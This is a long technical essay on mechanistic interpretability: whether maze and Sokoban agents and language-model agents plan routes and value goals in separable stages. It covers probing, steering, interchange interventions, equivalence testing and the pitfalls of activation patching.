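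In the two-reward maze, going left nets 4 points and going right nets 2.6. If the network scores and compares routes, it should hold something like a 4 for the left corridor and a 2.6 for the right one before the agent reaches the junction. Raising the 2.6 inside the network to 4.5 should then send the agent right, along the same route it would otherwise take to the reward on that side.

The timing matters because a network might choose the left route first and only then increase a value associated with it. A probe would read that value as a high score, although it had no effect on the choice. The third condition matters because a network can also represent accurate scores without using them to choose.

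### The value output is a single number

The DRC's value output, also called the critic, gives one estimate for the agent's whole situation, so it cannot rank the available routes.

Suppose one box is left, and the agent can finish the level in 7 moves or in 13. The last box earns 11 points, each move subtracts 0.1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. The shorter solution is then worth about 8.5 points and the longer one about 6.5. If the agent is going to take the shorter one, an accurate critic outputs about 8.5 and no value for the longer one, so its output doesn't provide two values to compare.

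The agent also doesn't use the critic's output to choose moves. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, the last recurrent layer feeds 256 hidden units, and two separate sets of weights turn these units into the policy output and the value output. Overwriting the value output therefore wouldn't change any move. Editing the 256 units could change both outputs, but only because the network computes both from those units.

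An agent could still use a critic for valuation by predicting where each option leads and estimating the value of each result. Nobody programmed the DRC to do this, but it may have learned something similar in its recurrent layers.

### The value probe that found no route scores

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such scores by training probes to predict the critic's output. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of its variance, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent.

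If the network kept a value for each candidate route, the single-square probes might have shown one level along one route and a different level along another. The researchers checked the probes' outputs by eye and found no such pattern.

The researchers think the whole-board probes work by indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on. Probes given only each channel's average over the board did almost as well, explaining 95.2 to 99.5 per cent of the variance. Every target earns the same reward, so the number of steps left almost determines the value. The probes could therefore be measuring the length of the current plan, even if the network computes no scores for the alternatives.

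The researchers also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines possible positions one after another. The network did not reliably need more thinking time on levels where A* had to examine more positions.

The third version of the paper concludes with "low confidence" that the DRC does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the one with the highest value. The experiments showed one plan replacing another, but revealed neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for comparing plans. The low confidence is appropriate because the probes were trained to predict the critic's output and could easily have missed route scores on some other scale.

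### Two routes competing

The group's later work on path channels found both missing pieces, at least for routes from one box to one target. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the same study under another title, followed a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. The ticks in each step are numbered 0 to 2.

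| Time | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Parts of both routes are visible, and "box down" and "box right" are about equally active at the box's square |
| The next few ticks | Both routes grow from the box and from the target |
| Step 1, tick 2 | One direction wins at the box's square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | The extension of the routes is complete |

A winner-takes-all mechanism determines the direction at the box's square. At each square, a short-term path channel strengthens itself and inhibits the channels for the other directions, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active. The mechanism does not affect long-term channels, so plans for later pushes remain.

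In this level, the down-then-right route wins because "box down" strengthens itself slightly more than "box right" does. This tie-breaker is a fixed bias in the weights and doesn't depend on how good either route is.

To test the mechanism, the researchers set the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, whereas in the intact network the slightly stronger one shut off the other within the first few steps. This is the closest the Sokoban work comes to disabling a comparison while leaving the routes in place. However, the test used only one purpose-built level, so it does not show how often the edit would change the agent's behaviour or whether it would disturb routes elsewhere.

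The mechanism appeared early in training. The researchers compared the average weight from a channel to itself, *self*, with the average weight between channels for different directions, *cross*:

(*self* - *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|).

This measure rose from -1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of training. It equals +1 whenever *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are, so it shows when the pattern appeared but not when it reached full strength. The weights kept growing in magnitude, to about 0.5 for *self* and 0.2 for *cross*. Most of the networks trained from other starting weights developed the same pattern.

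### When the longer route wins

If the network scored routes by length, it should prefer a short route to a long one whenever it has both. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right.

The network extends every route by only a few squares per tick, so the shorter route usually connects the box to the target first. Inhibition then removes the longer one.

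The researchers removed the head start by writing both routes into the network's starting state, each with two squares missing. Both routes connected, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the shorter route won.

The network therefore seems to prefer short routes because they connect sooner. The longer route's six extra squares would add at least 0.6 points in step penalties, but the network still chose it when both routes had the same number of squares missing. This evidence comes from two starting states in one level, and the network might never produce such states by itself. A more direct test would leave two squares missing from the longer route and three from the shorter one, to see whether the network chooses the longer route when it connects first.

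The straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones, so activation can be higher at the end of a straight route than at the end of a bent route of the same length. Routes used as controls should therefore match in how strongly and how quickly they connect, as well as in length.

Preset routes could also help distinguish a race between routes from a calculation that penalizes length. Suppose an experimenter writes complete routes to two goals into the network, with equal activation at the junction, and then makes one route longer. A network that subtracts a penalty for length should still turn away from the longer route. The extra length should have little effect on a network that prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

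### Path activations as a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations resemble a Q function, which estimates the total reward that follows from making a given move in a given state. The "box right" channel at a square plays a similar role for pushing a box right from there. The extension kernels spread positive signals from targets and negative signals from walls along a route, and when routes conflict, the network generally selects the more active one.

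However, the activations do not include the penalty of 0.1 per step, although a Q function trained on this game's rewards should include it. The winner-takes-all connections also favour some directions over others. Each square has its own activations, which influence those of neighbouring squares until the pattern settles, and no single number represents a whole route's value.

The researchers nevertheless describe the agent as having a learned value function and as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. This differs considerably from the negative finding in the 2024 study. Under that study's definition of search, the network has competing partial plans and a way to choose between them. It is less clear that the network evaluates the plans' outcomes, because a route that connects sooner can be selected regardless of how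 many points it would earn.

The activations only partly meet the conditions for valuation. Rival routes have different activations before the competition ends, but the competition itself pushes these activations apart, so activations measured late partly reflect the result. The earlier experiments showed that editing the activations changes the box's movements, but the same activations also represent the route. Raising "box right" at a square makes a push to the right more competitive and also writes that push into the plan.

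The argument for treating selection as a separate stage is based on the network's weights. The inhibitory connections are different from the kernels that extend routes, and the two emerged in distinct phases of training. Removing some of the inhibition left two routes instead of one. An experimenter might be able to alter the inhibitory connections so that the network selects a different route, without changing how either route is extended.

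However, selection happens on the same activations that the planner is still extending. In the two-route level, one direction became dominant at the box's square two ticks before the extension was complete. The other route then disappeared, so the selection changed what the planner had represented. Backtracking from walls also removes routes, through the extension kernels. A planner also has to choose a direction at a fork even when its goal is fixed, and both routes in the two-route level lead to the same target.

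The inhibitory connections may turn out to be separately modifiable, but that would not make them a valuation stage. A valuation stage has to take worth into account, and the targets in Sokoban are all worth the same. The closest the agent comes to choosing a goal is deciding which box to push next. It sometimes switches between boxes in a way that saves distance, but the researchers say their account does not explain how or when it does this.

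Retraining the network on targets with different rewards would show whether a target's value affects the competition. If it does, a segment that starts from a more valuable target might begin with higher activation, or the network might extend it faster. In either case, the target's value would be part of the route itself, so it would be difficult to change one without the other.

### Action values in language model agents

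Language models provide evidence of the opposite problem, in which a probe can read the relevant scores but the agent often acts against them. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two tasks.

In the first task, Grid, the agent tries to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares. The smaller Qwen model looped in this way on 81.2 per cent of maps and reached the goal on only 12.64 per cent.

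The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent searches for products, clicks on them and earns a reward from 0 to 1 depending on how well its purchase matches the instructions.

The researchers had to define an action's value differently in each task. In Grid, it is the negative of the shortest distance to the goal after the move, treating undiscovered squares as free. In WebShop, it is the expected final reward if the agent clicks on a product and then continues as usual, which they estimated by averaging 40 sampled continuations for each product. They left out searches because the agent can type any query.

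The activations come from before the model had written any reasoning or chosen an action, so the timing condition holds. In Grid, a linear probe used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. In WebShop, the probe used the difference between the activations for two product names to predict which product had the higher value.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the probe and the agent identified the better action in the same situations.

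| Task and model | Probe correct | Agent correct | Probe correct, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 97.9 | 41.4 | 58.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7 | 62.3 | 37.5 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 98.2 | 64.2 | 34.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 84.3 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 55.2 | 39.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 80.2 | 49.9 | 39.8 |

The reverse case, with the agent correct and the probe wrong, occurred in at most 1.8 per cent of situations in Grid and 12.7 per cent in WebShop. Luo and colleagues call the gap "value-policy dissociation".

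The WebShop figures need some caution. The agents did little better than chance, but they were choosing between products they often clicked on themselves, and some of these may have been almost equally good. With only 40 continuations per product, random variation could also have reversed the order of two similar products.

In Grid, the probe performed well even where a known obstacle forced a detour. The goal's direction alone gives the wrong answer in those cases, so the probe was using other information too. But the prompt also contains the map, and a probe might be able to compute some of the detours from it. Training the same kind of probe on the map and the agent's coordinates would be a stricter control.

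Valuation is also hard to look for in Grid because there is one goal and no difference in worth, so an action's value is just the negative of the remaining distance. Another of the researchers' probes recovered the distance to the goal from every open square, but a planner could compute these distances without any valuation. WebShop is more relevant because its products bring different rewards, although its agent has no spatial routes to compare.

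### Steering towards the better action

If the agents used the values that the probes read, editing those values should change the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues measured this effect as the change in the log-odds, log π(better) - log π(worse), per unit of editing strength, where π is the probability of an action and "better" means better according to the probe.

They first changed the activations along the probe's direction, by the amount the probe's scale implied. This had little effect on the choice in any layer. Larger edits in the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently across the tasks. The probes had therefore found a score for each option that was present before the choice but did not control it in the way valuation should.

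The researchers then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport. They collected pairs of activations that differed by Δ*h* and whose values differed by Δ*v*, and fitted a matrix *B* so that

Δ*h* ≈ *B*Δ*v*.

To make an action look better, they multiplied the desired change in value by *B* and added the result to the activations. These edits shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a scrambled version of *B* reproduced the pattern.

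These edits may change more than value. In Grid, each pair came from two copies of a prompt, one with a neighbouring square marked as blocked and the other with it marked as free. The difference in activations therefore reflects the obstacle and any change of route it causes, as well as the change in value. The researchers say they do not assume that only value information changes. An edit built from such pairs may make the network represent a square as blocked, which would alter the planner's input.

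The edits in Grid were also very strong. One unit of strength is meant to change the difference between two moves' distances to the goal by one step. The true difference is at most two steps, because the agent can get from one neighbouring square to another by going back through its current square. Yet the researchers used a strength of 12.5 for both Qwen models and 4 for GPT-OSS-20B when they tested the edits over whole episodes.

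In the patching experiments by Arghal and colleagues, copying activations at a single layer never changed GPT-OSS-20B's move. Here, edits at one layer changed 16.9 per cent of the same model's decisions in Grid. The results may differ partly because the edits went well beyond the differences between real positions, whereas the copied activations came from ordinary runs.

In the whole-episode tests, the probe identified the better action and Natural Value Transport pushed the agent towards it. Results improved for every model in both tasks:

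| Model | Grid success rate | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.473 to 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.417 to 0.458 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.358 to 0.452 |

The Grid results come from 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is six more maps solved. When a proposed move led into a known obstacle or off the map, the researchers replaced it with the highest-scoring valid move, which may have contributed to the gains.

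These improvements show that the probe's rankings contain useful information and that the edits can shift behaviour. They would also occur if the edits bypassed the agent's own comparison and directly made the targeted action more likely. To show that an edit changes how the agent values an option, an experimenter would have to raise one option's score, let the agent compare the options, and find that the increase needed to reverse its choice depends on how good the other option is.

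## Running the two interventions together

To show that an agent's planner and valuation are separable, an experiment must change each one alone, change both together, and compare the results with the same agent unmodified. None of the Sokoban, cheese maze, Heist, Craftax and language model studies ran all four conditions. The cheese maze study combined two edits, but both changed goals.

### The four conditions

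The junction with three exits, where up and down lead to A and right leads to B, is a convenient place to run the test. As in the earlier two-goal example, A is worth 10 points and B is worth 8, and reaching either goal takes six steps, each of which loses the agent 0.5 points. The agent therefore picks A with probability 0.881. Suppose it normally gets there by going up.

The route edit should make the agent's route to A leave by the lower exit. The valuation edit should swap the worths that the network assigns to A and B, without changing where it represents the goals as being. The experiment then has five steps:

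1. Write down the predicted result for each condition, the largest change that will count as no change, and the smallest that will count as a successful edit.
2. Choose one route edit and one valuation edit using practice mazes, then stop adjusting them.
3. Run every test maze with no edit, with the route edit, with the valuation edit and with both.
4. Record the decoded route to each goal, the goal the agent reaches, and the share of runs in which it reaches either goal.
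5. Repeat everything with random edits of the same size, and on control agents whose structure is known.

The margins depend on what would matter in the task. The experimenter might accept a shift of up to 0.5 in the log-odds of choosing A after the route edit, because one extra step would shift them by the same amount. A fall of 0.5 would lower the probability of choosing A from 0.881 to 0.818. The valuation edit should lower the log-odds by 4, and the experimenter might require a fall of at least 3. This minimum is needed because edits that did nothing would pass every check for unwanted changes.

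Two exits lead to A, so the log-odds at the junction are

log[(π(up) + π(down)) / π(right)],

where π is the probability of each move. If the experimenter compared only up with right, a clean switch from the upper route to the lower one would look like a loss of interest in A.

| Measurement | Separable stages | One shared mechanism | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded routes after the valuation edit | Both stay the same | The route to A weakens or changes as B gains worth | Both get worse |
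| Goal choice after the route edit | A in about 88 per cent of runs | Shifts, although the new route is equally long | Drifts, and more runs reach neither goal |
| Both edits together | Lower route to A decoded; A chosen in about 12 per cent of runs | The effect of one edit depends on the other | More failures than with either edit alone |
| Success rate | About the same in all four conditions | May stay high | Falls |

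With both edits, the agent should usually go to B, so its behaviour seldom reveals its route to A. In 400 mazes, it should still choose A about 48 times, and it should leave by the lower exit in nearly all of those runs. When it doesn't choose A, the experimenter has to rely on the decoded route.

The timing of the decoding matters too. An agent might work out both routes, compare them, and then erase the route to the goal it rejected. If the experimenter decodes only after the choice, the valuation edit will seem to have destroyed the route to A. Decoding at every tick would show whether the route to A was intact when the agent compared them.

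The experimenter should then repeat the test with a route edit that lengthens A's route to twelve steps. This edit should lower the log-odds by 3 whether or not the worths are swapped. Henson's single module would also pass this check, so the decoded routes are the more important evidence.

In a DRC network retrained on a task with two goals, the route edit would naturally go in the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next move in 88.1 per cent of cases by editing the box and agent channels together. The edit should cover both the short-term and the long-term channels, because a plan for a later move passes from the long-term channels to the short-term ones once an earlier move through the same square is over. It should probably also cover all three layers, since Bush and colleagues could decode the plan about equally well from each.

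### Transplanting routes and worths

A harder test takes the route activations from a run on maze X and the worth activations from a run on maze Y, and copies both into a run on a third maze, M. If the stages are separable, the agent should behave as though it were in a maze with X's routes and Y's worths. The experimenter can choose the mazes so that only the full combination sends the agent to B:

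| Run | Worth of A and B | Steps to A and B | Net value of A and B | Predicted goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 7 and 3 | A |
| X | 10 and 5 | 12 and 6 | 4 and 2 | A |
| Y | 8 and 7 | 4 and 10 | 6 and 2 | A |
| M with X's routes | 10 and 6 | 12 and 6 | 4 and 3 | A |
| M with Y's worths | 8 and 7 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 4 | A |
| M with X's routes and Y's worths | 8 and 7 | 12 and 6 | 2 and 4 | B |

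The agent prefers A in all three original mazes, so copying a finished decision from any of them could not send it to B. The result also shows that the activations from Y contain Y's worths rather than its net values of 6 and 2, because with those net values the agent would still go to A.

The goals should be in the same squares in all three mazes, or the copied activations will encode conflicting goal positions. M should also contain both the six-step and the twelve-step corridor to A, with the shorter one blocked only in X, so that the agent can walk the copied route. Since M's picture still shows the shorter corridor as open, the planner may restore the shorter route. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the copying at every tick.

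This test is based on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop as a foundation for interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The theory defines when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The experimenter first assigns each variable in the algorithm to its own group of activations, with a rule for translating activations into values. The description is exact if changing a group of activations always has the same result, after translation, as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. As the paper defines it, an interchange intervention can use several source inputs at once, as long as the groups of activations do not overlap. The transplant is an interchange intervention with two sources.

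Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They set the network's weights by hand, and four of its units correspond to the first check and four others to the second.

Suppose both pairs match in the base input. If the first four units are copied from an input whose first pair does not match, and the other four from an input whose second pair matches, the answer should change to "false". There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two source inputs. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

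A maze agent is harder to test than this. Interchange interventions require a network without loops, so the experimenter must treat a recurrent agent's activations at each tick as separate variables. The agent may also encode routes and worths in the same channels. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by rotating the activations into new coordinates, copying some of them, and rotating back.

Even a perfect result would leave part of the question open, because the transplant changes the worths and routes that valuation compares, but not the rule for comparing them. To change the rule, the experimenter would have to edit the network's weights, for example to double the agent's penalty for each step, and then check that the decoded routes stay the same.

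### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It can be high even if the transplants do nothing. Suppose the algorithm predicts the agent's original move in 700 of 1,000 transplants. Transplants with no effect would then score 70 per cent. A score of 85 per cent might mean that the agent made the predicted move in only 150 of the 300 cases where the algorithm predicted a different move, so the experimenter should report those cases separately.

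The transplant score is also limited by how well the algorithm predicts the unedited agent. If it predicts that agent's move in only 92 per cent of mazes, a transplant score of 90 per cent is about as good as anyone could expect.

The score also depends on which interventions the experimenter samples, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. A common method is to decide at random, for each variable, whether to copy it from another run. If the routes and the worths each had a 10 per cent chance of being copied, only about 10 of 1,000 tests would copy both. With a 50 per cent chance, about 250 would. For the crossed question, it is better to fix in advance how many tests copy both.

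### How many mazes show that nothing changed

If the stages are separable, some things should stay the same, but finding "no significant difference" in a small test does not establish that they do. If the agent succeeds in 19 of 20 mazes without an edit and 16 of 20 others with it, the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, yet the success rate has fallen by 15 percentage points.

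An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out every change larger than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the decoded route to A is correct in 96 per cent of mazes without the valuation edit and in 95 per cent of a separate sample with it, and the margin is 0.05. With *n* mazes per condition, the standard error of the change is

√[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.05) / *n*].

The 90 per cent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of -0.01. If the whole interval lies between -0.05 and 0.05, the experimenter can reject both a fall and a rise of 0.05 or more, each at the 5 per cent level.

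| Mazes per condition | 90% interval for the change | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | -0.058 to 0.038 | No significant difference | Inconclusive |
| 400 | -0.034 to 0.014 | No significant difference | Change is within the margin |
| 10,000 | -0.015 to -0.005 | Significant difference | Change is within the margin |

The observed change is the same in every row. With 100 mazes, the data are compatible with a fall of almost six points, so we can't conclude that the routes stayed intact. With 10,000 mazes, the edit clearly had some effect, but it was too small to matter by the standard set in advance.

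Running the same mazes in every condition gives more precise results because differences between mazes no longer add noise. Suppose the edit makes the decoded route wrong in 8 of 400 mazes and corrects it in 4. The change is still -0.01, but the interval narrows to between -0.024 and 0.004.

All of these intervals are valid only if the experimenter chose the number of mazes beforehand. Checking the results after every hundred mazes and stopping as soon as the interval fits inside the margin makes a pass by chance more likely. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results.

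A basic 95 per cent interval for an average of scores between 0 and 1 has a half-width of √[log(2/0.05) / (2*n*)], where *n* is the number of tests. With 400 tests, the half-width is 0.068, compared with 0.142 for the simplest interval that allows for repeated checking. In Asiaee's experiments, confidence sequences that adapt to the variability of the data reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. For a small maze agent, fixing a large sample in advance may be easier.

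### Activations outside the normal range

If an edit puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, a large sample doesn't fix the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the edit only copies activations from natural states. For example, suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a point 1.41*r* from the centre, which is outside the circle and so not a natural state for that class.

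A particular danger of the transplant is that it can combine a goal value and a route length that never occurred together in training. For example, if short routes never led to valuable goals in training, copying in a high goal value alongside a short route could have unpredictable effects.

Such an edit can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to the activations for a B input. This switched the network's decision to A, but in one of the two cases they tried, the switch came entirely from a unit that had been inactive for every natural input. That result therefore gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

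Other side effects appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produced class A when a context signal was below 0.75 and a third class, C, when the signal was above 0.75. Without the edit, the network would produce C only if the signal reached at least 1. Similarly, a route edit could seem harmless alone but disrupt the agent's choice when combined with the valuation edit. The crossed test would then show an interaction that the normal network does not have.

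Two warning signs are edited activations that lie further from natural ones than natural ones lie from each other, and units that become active only under the edit. The offsets that redirected the Heist agent are worth checking for both. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations and testing the edit in several contexts. They also suggest moving the edited state to the nearest natural one to see whether the effect survives.

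In a synthetic task, training the patch to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the intended values reduced the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007, while the patch's accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Smaller distances lower the risk of activating a hidden pathway but do not remove it. In maze experiments, the experimenter can build a real maze with X's routes and Y's worths and compare the agent's activations in it with the transplanted ones.

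### Backup components and counterweights

An edit can also seem to have no effect because another part of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that gathers information from earlier words) with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and other layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of what the replacement had removed from the score, so replacing the output of a layer that contributed 10 units would lower the score by only about 3.

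In the crossed test, compensation could make a successful valuation edit look weak or create an interaction between the two edits. Suppose the network keeps a backup copy of each goal's value, and the route edit accidentally damages it. The valuation edit alone would change the choice little, because the network would use the backup, but both edits together would change it a lot.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the network reacts to the damage at all. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in those neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at -1 it is what the opposite statement would produce. Within this range,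 the contribution *E* of a later component was roughly a straight line:

*E* = *own* + γλ.

If *own* is 1 and γ is -3, the component contributes -2 in the normal network and +1 when λ is 0. Its contribution rises because the component always opposes the main signal, and removing the signal removes that opposition. An experimenter who tried only these two doses might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind.

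It is unclear whether the same explanation covers the attention layers in McGrath and colleagues' model, and neither study tested a maze agent. Either way, the experimenter should apply each edit at several strengths, record how later components respond, and check whether the interaction persists when the edit also covers any backups. A response that grows linearly with the strength of the edit suggests a fixed counteracting effect, whereas one that appears suddenly above some strength looks more like a backup switching on.

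### Patches that work through dormant directions

Some methods learn which part of the activations to copy. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction so that copying the activations along it produces the output an experimenter wants. Makelov and colleagues describe how such a patch can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The following numbers illustrate the problem in a network with three hidden units:

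- the first unit copies the input, but the output ignores it;
- the second unit is always zero, and the output adds twice its value;
- the third unit copies the input, and the output adds its value.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. If we copy only the direction that combines the first two units equally from the second run into the first, the units become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch has the desired effect even though the third unit, which normally carries the information, has not changed. It uses variation in the first unit, which does not normally affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally dormant.

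*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch along the rest. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the patch no longer has any effect. The second is to compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts. Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation of the published case, but the checks take little effort and are worth running anyway.

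Learned patches can also have too large an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared them with copying the network's whole state at the same place, which involves no training. In one small language model, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the patch to match the natural effect instead of training it to make its effect as large as possible.

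In the crossed test, an experimenter who records only which goal the agent chooses can miss an oversized edit. If the valuation edit lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 12 instead of 4, the agent will almost always choose B, and a longer route to A will make no visible difference. The experimenter should therefore measure the log-odds and compare the edit's effect with the effect of copying the whole state.

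That comparison would not detect the dormant unit in the example above, because the learned patch and the whole state both raise the output from 1 to 3. So an experimenter needs both kinds of check.

### Maps and explanations that fit too easily

A more flexible method of matching activations to an algorithm's variables can find a match that the network does not use. Grant and colleagues report an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align a network with any algorithm. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues also found that even a linear map could sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the map might be learning the task itself.

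A map is too flexible if it finds separate routes and worths in a reactive agent or in a network with random weights. It should also fail when the experimenter tries to fit it to a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as one that prefers the goal with the lower net value. The safest approach is to use a simple map, such as a fixed list of channels, and test it on mazes that weren't used to choose it.

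Several explanations may still fit the same data. Grant and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues, among others, showing that circuits can be redundant or combine in ways that are hard to enumerate. If two circuits can each produce the agent's choice, finding one does not show that the other is inactive.

Two algorithms can also agree on every ordinary input and differ only under intervention. One of Geiger and colleagues' example networks receives two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs the larger. Its three hidden units compute *a* - *b* and *b* - *a*, each set to zero if negative, and *a* + *b*. The output is half their sum. With net values of 7 and 5, the units are 2, 0 and 12, and the output is 7. An algorithm that first decides which number is larger and then outputs that number would give the same answer for every pair.

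Copying the first two units from a run on 5 and 7 into a run on 7 and 5 distinguishes between the explanations. If those units held only a decision that the second number is larger, the network would output the second number, 5. In the actual network, the units become 0, 2 and 12, and the output remains 7. Before running the crossed test, the experimenter should list the rival accounts of the agent and look for edits like this one, for which the accounts predict different results.

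## Why separability does not show which stage comes first

Two agents can choose the same goals and walk the same routes in all four conditions of the crossed test, even though one plans its routes before choosing a goal and the other plans them afterwards. Building such a pair shows which measurements could reveal the order.

### Two agents with opposite orders

Both agents face the three-exit junction from the crossed test. As before, goal A is worth 10 points, goal B is worth 8, and the routes are six steps long, with 0.5 points deducted per step. Both agents contain the same planner, which takes a goal and returns a shortest route to it. When two routes are equally short, a setting in the planner determines which one it returns. For A, the setting starts at "up".

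Agent 1 plans first:

1. It runs the planner for both goals and stores the two routes.
2. It counts the steps in each route and subtracts 0.5 points per step from the goal's worth.
3. It picks a goal at random, with log-odds of choosing A equal to A's net value minus B's.
4. It follows the stored route to the goal it picked.

Agent 2 chooses first:

1. It estimates the number of steps to each goal from the picture of the maze. The estimator outputs one number per goal and no moves.
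2. It subtracts 0.5 points per estimated step from the goal's worth.
3. It picks a goal by the same rule as Agent 1.
4. It runs the planner for that goal only, and follows the route.

If Agent 2's estimates are always right, this table describes both agents:

| Change | P(A) | Exit taken on the way to A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | Up |
| Planner's setting switched to "down" | 0.881 | Down |
| Worths swapped | 0.119 | Up |
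| Both changes | 0.119 | Down |

The match is exact. Let *w* be a goal's worth, *n* the number of steps in the planner's route to it, and *e* Agent 2's estimate of that number. The log-odds of choosing A are:

Agent 1: (*w*_A - 0.5*n*_A) - (*w*_B - 0.5*n*_B)

Agent 2: (*w*_A - 0.5*e*_A) - (*w*_B - 0.5*e*_B)

The two formulas are equal whenever *e* equals *n* for both goals. Swapping the worths changes both formulas by the same amount. Switching to an equally long route changes neither, and both agents then walk the new route. Every combination of goal and route is therefore equally likely in the two agents, so running more mazes would not show which stage comes first. Lengthening A's corridors does not help, because it raises *n* and *e* together.

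Both agents are separable by Sternberg's criterion, because switching the planner's setting does not change the comparison rule, and doubling the penalty per step in the comparison does not change the planner.

If Agent 2's estimates were rough, its choices would differ from Agent 1's in some mazes, perhaps those with winding corridors. This difference would show that the agent misjudges winding corridors, but not whether it does so before or after planning routes. Agent 1 would make the same mistakes if it miscounted the steps in winding routes.

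The crossed test also includes decoding the routes to both goals. The agents do differ here, because Agent 2 never has a route to the goal it rejects. An experimenter who decoded only the route to the chosen goal would miss this difference.

### The same problem in reaction-time research

Psychologists have faced this problem since Sternberg introduced the additive-factor method in 1969. They use it to look for stages by testing whether two factors have additive effects on reaction time. Suppose a person needs 200 milliseconds to identify a colour and 300 to retrieve its name. A paler colour adds 40 milliseconds to the first process, and a conflicting word adds 70 to the second. The reaction times in the four conditions are then 500, 540, 570 and 610 milliseconds, and they would be the same if the processes ran in the opposite order.

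Identification presumably comes first, because a person cannot retrieve a colour's name before identifying the colour. But we infer this order from the task, not from the reaction times. Sternberg notes that reaction times alone cannot even show whether two processes run one after the other or alternate repeatedly.

Schweickert, Fisher and Goldstein (2010), in *Additive Factors and Stages of Mental Processes in Task Networks*, extended the method to tasks in which some processes run at the same time. They drew each process as an arrow in a network. In one version, a process starts when all the processes leading into it have finished, so the longest path through the network determines the reaction time. They proved that two successive processes have additive effects at all possible durations if and only if there is a cut between them, a point that every path passes through.

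Additive effects at one set of durations are weaker evidence. Suppose a third process runs alongside the identification and naming of the colour. If it takes 450 milliseconds, it has no effect on the reaction times. If it takes 600 milliseconds, the four conditions take 600, 600, 600 and 610 milliseconds, and the effects are no longer additive.

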